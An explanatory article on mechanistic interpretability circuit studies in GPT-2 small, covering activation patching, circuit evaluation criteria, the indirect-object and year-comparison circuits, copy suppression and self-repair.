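# Circuit Case Studies in Pretrained Language Models

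## What a circuit account claims and how it is checked

A circuit case study tries to work out which internal parts of a trained language model produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers, and how they do it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the procedure a neural network carries out from the numbers it has learned. The task is often compared to recovering source code from a compiled program. Most case studies use models that are small by present standards or whose weights anyone can download, because researchers have to read and overwrite the model's internal values. A common choice is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

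### The parts of a transformer

A competent model continues the prompt "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this example treats each of the four words as one token. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Most of the methods below rely on separating this sum into its terms.

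To predict the word after "in", the model needs information about "Louvre" at the position of "in", two tokens further on. *Attention heads* do this moving of information between positions, and each head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key part determines where the head reads. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at the current position and each earlier one, and the match between query and key (their dot product) sets how much weight each position gets. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and in what form it writes the result. If x(j) is the residual stream at position j and A(i, j) the attention weight from position i to position j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

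sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O · W_V · x(j)

The query-key part determines A, and the output-value part consists of the matrices W_V and W_O. Case studies name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so "9.6" means layer 9, head 6.

After the heads, each layer has an *MLP*, a feed-forward block that works on one token position at a time. For instance, an MLP at "Louvre" might add the museum's city to the representation there, and a later head could then move that information to "in". MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding them than in understanding heads.

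After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. The *logit lens*, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist, applies the same matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token has the highest logit at that point. It can miss information that is present in the residual stream in a form the unembedding matrix does not pick up.

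One small arrangement of heads recurs so often that later sections treat it as a basic component. Suppose the prompt is extended to "The Louvre is in Paris. The Louvre is in". The answer is now in the prompt, so a model can copy it instead of recalling it. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before and copies information about that token into the current position, so the position of "Paris" now holds the information "preceded by 'in'". In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final "in" forms a query that matches this key, so it attends to "Paris", and its output-value part raises the logit of "Paris". Elhage and colleagues, who worked out the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, use the term *composition* when the output of one head feeds the query, key or value of another. The mechanism doesn't depend on geographic knowledge, so if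 the first sentence had put the Louvre in Oslo, the same induction head would have raised the logit of "Oslo".

So a model can reach the same answer by two quite different routes, depending on the prompt. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the choice of dataset as part of what defines a "behaviour", and warn against using evidence for a narrow explanation to support a broader one.

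### Circuits, and three claims about a component

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, usually heads and MLPs. An edge runs from a component to any later one that can read its output from the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a *circuit* as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Since all layers share the residual stream, edges join distant layers as well as neighbouring ones, and their number grows fast with model size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the graphs for Pythia, a family of open models in a range of sizes, have 1,324 edges at 70 million parameters and 80,581 at 1.4 billion.

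A sentence like "head 9.6 handles the city" is ambiguous, and its readings are easy to confuse. It may mean that the head's output *carries information* about the city, so that someone inspecting the output, typically with a small trained classifier called a "probe", could tell Paris prompts from Rome prompts. Later components may or may not use that information. Or the sentence may mean that the head *affects the answer*, so that changing its output changes the model's preference for "Paris". Only an intervention can establish this, and even then the head may matter for a reason unrelated to the city, such as supplying a constant that later layers depend on.

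It may instead mean that the head *performs a named role*, such as copying a city's name from the position it attends to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that localization, or finding which parts matter, does not consider what those parts compute. A claim about a role therefore needs its own test. To test whether a head copies names, Wang and colleagues took an early residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether that name had one of the five highest logits. This test shows what the head would write if it attended to the name. Researchers use its attention weights to check whether it does attend there.

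### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which overwrites a component's output with something uninformative. *Zero ablation* writes zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset. *Mean ablation* therefore writes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. If the set consists of sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in", the average keeps what those sentences share (a place name comes next) and loses which landmark it was. What the ablation removes thus depends on the reference set. *Resample ablation* writes the component's output from a single other prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) relays the argument for this method, which is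 that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could be in. A value from a real prompt is safer in this respect, though the run still mixes values from two different prompts.

*Activation patching* generalises this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt ("The Louvre is in") and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces a single component's activation with its saved clean value. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

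The usual yardstick is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose a head gives the following invented numbers:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Clean, with the head's corrupted output | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Swapping the landmark lowers the logit difference by 8, from 5 to −3. Restoring this one head's clean output raises it to 3. Zhang and Nanda divide the recovery by the whole gap, which gives (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 0.75, so the head restores three quarters of the lost preference. The last row shows the reverse experiment, in which putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run removes only 4 of the 8 points.

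Patching clean activations into a corrupted run is called *denoising*, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called *noising*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If component C needs the right input from both A and B, denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still provides the right input. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment would then wrongly dismiss A. Denoising can also hide earlier steps, because a late component's clean activation already reflects all the upstream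 computation, so patching it can restore the answer without revealing how that computation worked.

Which components patching finds also depends on what the two prompts have in common. Replacing "Louvre" with "Colosseum" locates components that respond to the specific landmark, but not those that only register that a place name should come next, because both prompts call for one. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would instead locate components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

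Unlike the probability of "Paris", the difference between the two logits isolates the choice between the cities, because a component that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. The difference is also close to additive, like the residual stream, whereas the same change of 2 in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the difference can also grow because the logit for "Rome" falls. If the patched run in the table had given 9 for "Paris" and 6 for "Rome", the difference would again be 3 and the score again 0.75, even though the patch would have made "Paris" more likely only by lowering the logit for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason.

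Ordinary patching lets a changed activation influence everything downstream. *Path patching* confines the change to chosen connections. Say head A matters for the answer. It might write towards "Paris" directly, or it might only steer where a later head B attends. To separate these, a researcher feeds A's corrupted output to B alone, while every other component still receives A's clean output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea to any set of paths, by giving each path its own copy of the input. A network of two blocks, f0 and f1, computes f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. Numbering the four occurrences of x gives

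f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

and each numbered input can now hold either the clean or the corrupted prompt. The claim that f1 makes no use of f0's output becomes a prediction: corrupting x3 alone should change nothing.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers find a candidate circuit by patching one component at a time, then check it by running the whole subgraph with everything outside it ablated. Wang and colleagues devised three criteria for this check while studying how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object of a sentence. In these criteria, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference over the dataset.

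*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit alone does as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

This can hold for a badly incomplete circuit. Imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C1 and C2, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C1 by itself is perfectly faithful, and yet half the mechanism is missing. *Completeness* catches this by requiring that circuit and model stay alike under damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

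|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small,

where "∖ K" means "with K ablated". Taking K to be all of C1 leaves the supposed circuit empty and useless, while the model still answers through C2, so the score is large and C1 fails. Nobody can try every K, since a circuit of only 20 components has over a million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets at random, removed whole groups of similar heads, and ran a greedy search for the most damaging choice.

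*Minimality* guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit components such that

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

This means v must make a difference in at least one setting. K is needed because parts can be redundant, in which case a component of C1 looks useless until C2 is removed. Many studies skip this test, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible circuit.

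Later work mostly reports a normalised score. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure, often the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) matters because a fully ablated model may still lean one way. If the model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the empty circuit 1, then faithfulness is 3/4, not 4/5. Marks and colleagues measure completeness by applying the same formula to everything *except* the circuit. Here the ideal is 0, which confusingly makes a low completeness score the good one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps this convention. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also prefers removing the whole circuit, on the ground that too small a sample of subsets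 K gives unreliable results. The price is that a single removal examines only one kind of damage.

A circuit can have a normalised score of 1 and still differ from the model. Some heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can score above 1, or score 1 if it also omits helpful parts. Errors can also cancel out in the average. A circuit that is overconfident on half the prompts and underconfident on the other half can match the model's mean exactly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures how well a circuit performs separately from how closely it matches the model, and computes both across a range of circuit sizes. The scores also depend on the details of the ablation, which matters when judging the published circuits.

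### Automated discovery and feature-level methods

In a manual analysis, a person decides which component to patch next and interprets each one along the way. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, trying to cut each incoming edge by substituting the value from a corrupted prompt. If the cut moves the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold, the edge stays out. This takes a run of the model for every edge tried. *Edge attribution patching*, the method of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), replaces those runs with an estimate:

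effect ≈ (gradient of m at the clean activation) · (corrupted activation − clean activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass then score all the edges for a pair of prompts. The estimate is linear, so it is inaccurate where the true response is curved. To reduce this error, a common variant called "integrated gradients" averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Both methods return a subgraph, which supports a claim about what affects the answer, but finding out what the parts do takes further work.

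That is hard when a single head or neuron takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so feature-level methods try to avoid the problem by using different units. A *sparse autoencoder* is an add-on network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active *features*, directions that ideally each stand for something a person can name, plus an error term for the remainder. Marks and colleagues build circuits out of these features and keep the error terms as nodes. A *transcoder* is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using sparse features, so that a researcher can follow a feature through the block. An *attribution graph* maps how strongly each active feature influenced later features and finally the logits on one prompt, for instance from "Louvre" through a feature for Paris to the word "Paris". When transcoders replace the MLPs, the graph describes the substitute model,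 and showing that the same features matter in the original model requires a further intervention there.

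## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so Wang and colleagues named the task *indirect object identification*. They chose it partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this, and which parts of the model are involved. They explained the behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, which several later groups have re-analyzed.

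The researchers made the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects, using both orders of the first two names. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. The model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

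For ablation, they needed reference prompts without the information the task depends on. They used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as the task prompts but no repeated name, so no single answer is right. Averaging a head's output over these sentences removes any trace of a repeated name. Ordinary task prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept that information.

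### From the answer back to the repeated name

The table lists the seven classes roughly in the order in which they act on the example.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" stood |
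| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" stood |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers attention off "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | towards "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | against "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies, often "Mary" | mostly towards "Mary", once the name movers are gone |

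Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits. They first used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits at the final "to" with its contribution from the three-name prompts. Only a few late heads mattered much. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these *name movers* put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit (correlation above 0.81). They also passed the copying test described earlier more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and its attention determines whether that is Mary or John.

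Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. In a repeat of the copying test with the sign of the output-value matrix flipped, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". A name mover's attention depends on its query at the final "to", so they patched each earlier head's contribution to those queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John", so these are called *S-inhibition* heads, where S stands for the subject. The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. *Talking Heads* (2024) adds that the inhibition signal travels to the name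 movers mainly through a single component of the inhibition head's weights.

The S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the first "John" but read from the position of the second, so some earlier head must have written information about the first "John" there. Patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read identified four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. On sequences of random tokens, they also attend strongly to any earlier copy of the current token, which supports calling them *duplicate-token heads*.

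The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. They also copy like induction heads on repeated random sequences. Patching their keys at "went" showed that they rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which also attend mainly to the preceding token on random text. Three more heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) complete the two classes and appear to act by changing the S-inhibition heads' keys.

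Unexpectedly, the S-inhibition heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as information about where the first "John" was. After the second "John", an ordinary induction head promotes "went", which doesn't help choose a name. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how this works, and they say they skipped some checks on both the induction and the duplicate-token heads for lack of time.

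### The name or its place

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers in two ways. It could pass on the *name* ("avoid John, wherever he is") or the *place* ("avoid the second of the two names, whoever it is"). In the example the two instructions have the same effect. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and patched them into the run on the original prompt. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") keeps the repeated name and changes its place. Replacing both names throughout with new ones keeps the place and makes the name irrelevant. Combining such changes gave six cases, with these logit differences for "Mary" over "John":

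| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Place unchanged | Place swapped |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

Here P is 1 if the place is the original one and −1 if it is swapped, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Place counts for more than twice as much as name, so swapping only the place makes "John" the more likely prediction, even though the patched signal still marks John as the name to avoid.

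The place information comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with a changed place had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the prompts changed the name but kept the place, the figure was below 8%. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name directly from the second "John", which they already attend to.

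The meaning of "place" in the model was harder to determine. Lengthening the start of the prompt left the logit difference at 3.57, so absolute position in the text does not matter. Wang and colleagues expected "place" to mean the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) decomposed the output of attention layer 5 into features and found that the ones that mattered responded to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after the word "and". The paper tested this by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from prompts that kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but differed in almost every other respect. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to zeroing the outputs of both layers at that position.

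That finding also suggests what the induction heads contribute. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the word after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head at the second "John" promotes "and". Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe this step in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They report that the final "to" picks up the resulting signal, which points to the name after "and", and the name movers copy that name. When Mary comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store", the same heads carry quite different features. "Mary" then activates a feature for the likely main topic of the text, and the name movers use that feature to locate the name. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on single prompts. If they are right, the three-step procedure describes the result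 of the computation better than its steps, because "drop the repeated name" covers two mechanisms, and the order of the names determines which one the model uses.

### The circuit on its authors' own tests

The circuit did well on faithfulness. With every other head mean-ablated, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit also met the minimality criterion, though narrowly for some heads. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 cut the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the largest change Wang and colleagues reported was from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

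The circuit was weakest on completeness. It still behaved much like the full model when the researchers removed random subsets of the circuit's heads from both, or one class at a time. But a greedy search, which repeatedly added the head from a random sample that most widened the gap between the two, found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. One such set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix heads from different classes, they indicate that the circuit is missing something but not what it is missing.

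A comparison with a smaller circuit makes the faithfulness score look less impressive. The researchers built a "naïve" version with no backup or negative heads and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate-token classes. This 13-head circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full 26-head circuit. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, which is some evidence that the extra heads belong in the circuit. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits did about equally badly. Later researchers tested the full circuit on individual prompts and with other kinds of ablation, and found that a good average score leaves many questions about the circuit unanswered.

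The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues kept them running in all the tests above, reasoning that only attention heads can move information between positions. Yet ablating only the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP had little effect, but ablating all the MLPs after the first together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. So the 26 heads account for how information about names moves through the sentence, but the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs in every layer contribute.

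The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. They inserted an unrelated sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, that rate was 0.4%, so merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that repetition matters, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

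### Negative heads as copy suppression

It is odd for a trained model to contain heads that push down the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the model less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on general web text and found that its function is not specific to names. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

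They checked both halves of this in the head's weights. For the output half, they computed which logits the head would lower if it attended to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. For the attention half, they built a query from the direction that predicts a token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. In 95.7% of cases, the best match was the predicted token's own key. Head 10.7 thus tends to attend to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, and to lower that token's logit.

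To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they stripped it down. They kept only its suppression of the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. Then they compared the model's output distribution with the original, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect on the output ablated)

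This explanation accounted for 76.9% of the effect. That is unusually high for an account of one head on general text, but it leaves almost a quarter unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also say they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the prompt, so the negative heads suppress that name, though not enough to change the top prediction. A researcher who had seen only this dataset could easily have concluded that GPT-2 small has heads for getting names wrong. As for hedging, removing 10.7's direct effect on the output did change the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't think this settles why such heads form. Calibration could be a by-product, and they also consider that training may have produced the head simply to correct naive copying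 by earlier layers.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The other surprise was that the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. Heads that had contributed little before now wrote "Mary", and the negative heads suppressed that name less (10.7 even switched to promoting it). The researchers added eight of the newly active heads to the circuit as *backup name movers*. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and suppresses it.

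They guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout may add to the effect in GPT-2, but a model can evidently develop it without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer on prompts asking for facts, a later attention layer often contributed more, partly compensating for the ablated layer.

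This phenomenon is now called *self-repair*, and several mechanisms produce it. One is copy suppression, since the negative heads have nothing to suppress if the name movers no longer predict "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative heads. Another mechanism involves the backup heads. Judging from the weights, they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend more to "Mary" and copy her name. It is still unclear what signal normally reduces their attention. Most backup heads hardly changed their behaviour when their input no longer contained the obvious candidate, the "Mary" direction that the name movers write into the residual stream.

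Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from single tasks to general text and several model families. They measured a head's *direct effect*, which is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components, and compared it with the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

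Some of this repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes logits. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and what remains has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer the figure only as a rough guide. Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is 0.3. A few neurons often do much of this cancelling, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

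Rushing and Nanda also cast doubt on the label "backup". They saw the backup name movers moving names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they fed these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names in this task too. They tentatively suggest that many heads can do the job, and that the earliest one to read the signal does it and leaves the later ones inactive. This explanation fits the name movers quite well but other heads less well, because the model does not seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are ablated.

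For someone looking for a circuit, self-repair causes two errors at once. Ablating a name mover makes it look unimportant, because the backups compensate, and ablating a backup makes it look unimportant because it was idle anyway. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deal with the second error by measuring each head twice:

score = (effect of ablating the head once the name movers are gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

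A backup head scores high, while an irrelevant head or one that matters equally in both conditions scores near zero. On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance.

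They also tested whether the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their earlier outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The method separated backups from other heads even better with the LayerNorm normalisation held fixed, so at least in these experiments, the compensation comes from a change in what particular heads do rather than from LayerNorm.

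The method also narrowed the completeness gap. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost when the name movers were removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 without any backups, by 0.30 with the eight documented backups, and by 0.24 with the method's own top eight. A cruder ranking, which took the heads with the largest effects after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18, but ablating its heads disturbed the model in ways that ablating the documented backups did not. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads. The documented list is itself somewhat uncertain, because Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups with a cut-off they called arbitrary, a 2% effect on the logit difference, and left out heads that already belonged to another class. The new method also needs the main circuit as input before it can look for backups,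 which limits its use on unfamiliar behaviours.

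## How GPT-2 small compares years

In the name task, the right answer is already in the prompt, so attention heads can copy it. A sensible continuation of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is a two-digit number above 32, but the prompt contains no such number to copy. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced how GPT-2 small produces such a number. Most of the computation happens in the MLPs, which the analysis of the name circuit had left unexplained.

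### The task and its measures

The researchers filled the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" with 120 nouns for things that take time, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". XX is the century and YY the start year within it. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32", but it keeps some common years whole. "1700", for instance, is a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in ordinary tokenized text. The researchers excluded such years and used values of YY from 02 to 98.

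A logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one, and here there are often dozens of each. Hanna and colleagues therefore added up probabilities, where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) over all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) over all y ≤ YY)

For 1732, this is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32. It ranges from −1 to 1. A model that ignored the start year and always answered "99" would get a perfect score, so they also measured how abruptly the probabilities change at the start year:

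cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely continuation was always a valid year, but the probabilities fell off 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training data seldom last longer.

For patching, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the years after 32 then raises the years after 01, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32. This pushes the model towards specific errors, which makes an important component easy to spot. The heads that read the start year also attend to it less when it is 01, so the patch weakens their signal as well as changing its content.

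### From the start year to the later years

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. At the last position, MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. The MLPs rely on attention heads for the start year, and patching each MLP's inputs showed how it reaches them. MLPs 10 and 11 depend mostly on the MLPs before them, MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

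All seven heads attend from the last position to the two digits of the start year. When the start year is 32, the logit lens shows their outputs raising "32" above every other token in the vocabulary. The researchers interpret this as a signal that passes the start year to the later MLPs. It would be wrong as a prediction, since the correct answer must be later than 32.

To see what the MLPs do with this signal, they applied the logit lens to each MLP's output and drew a grid with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year. A component that only repeats the start year produces a diagonal line. One that separates later years from earlier ones produces a triangle, because in every row it raises the logits of the years to the right of the diagonal. MLPs 9 and 10 produce this triangle. MLP 11 raises the logits of only about the first 50 years after the start, which in effect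 limits how long the event can last.

MLP 8 produces a diagonal, as the heads do, so it seems to prepare the input for the other MLPs. Patching results support this. Corrupting MLP 8's direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting what it passes through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct contribution mattered more than the indirect one (56% versus 16%), and MLP 9 was in between (28% versus 32%).

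The logit lens skips the final LayerNorm, which could distort these pictures, so the researchers also measured how the real logits changed when they patched each direct path. They found the same patterns with different magnitudes.

### What single neurons contribute

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one at a time had almost no effect on the task. The few that matter can't compare years individually, for a simple reason. If the start year is s, a neuron changes the logit of end year y by

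a(s) · w(y)

Here a(s) is the neuron's activation and w(y) is a fixed number given by the model's weights. The start year determines the size of the neuron's effect, not which end years it makes more likely relative to others. But the task requires a threshold that moves with the start year.

Several neurons together can produce a threshold. Suppose neuron A raises all years after 30 and neuron B raises all years after 50. If only A is active for a start year of 32 and only B for a start year of 52, their sum has a threshold in roughly the right place in both cases. The real neurons don't all follow this pattern. The fourth most important one raises late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers all years when the start year falls in about the last decade of the century, where few right answers remain. Adding up the contributions of the top ten gives a blurred version of the triangle,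 and with the top 100 or 200 the logits step up consistently between YY and YY + 1.

### How much the circuit recovers

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompt only to the paths in it and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they swapped the prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early. The rest of the model evidently can't do the task without these paths.

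The circuit in this test begins at the seven heads and doesn't explain how their inputs are computed. An extended version starts from the tokens. It adds MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which help to build the representation of the start year that the seven heads read. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, so adding these steps lowered the score very little. However, the researchers left the heads' queries uncorrupted in that test, so it doesn't explain what determines which tokens the heads attend to.

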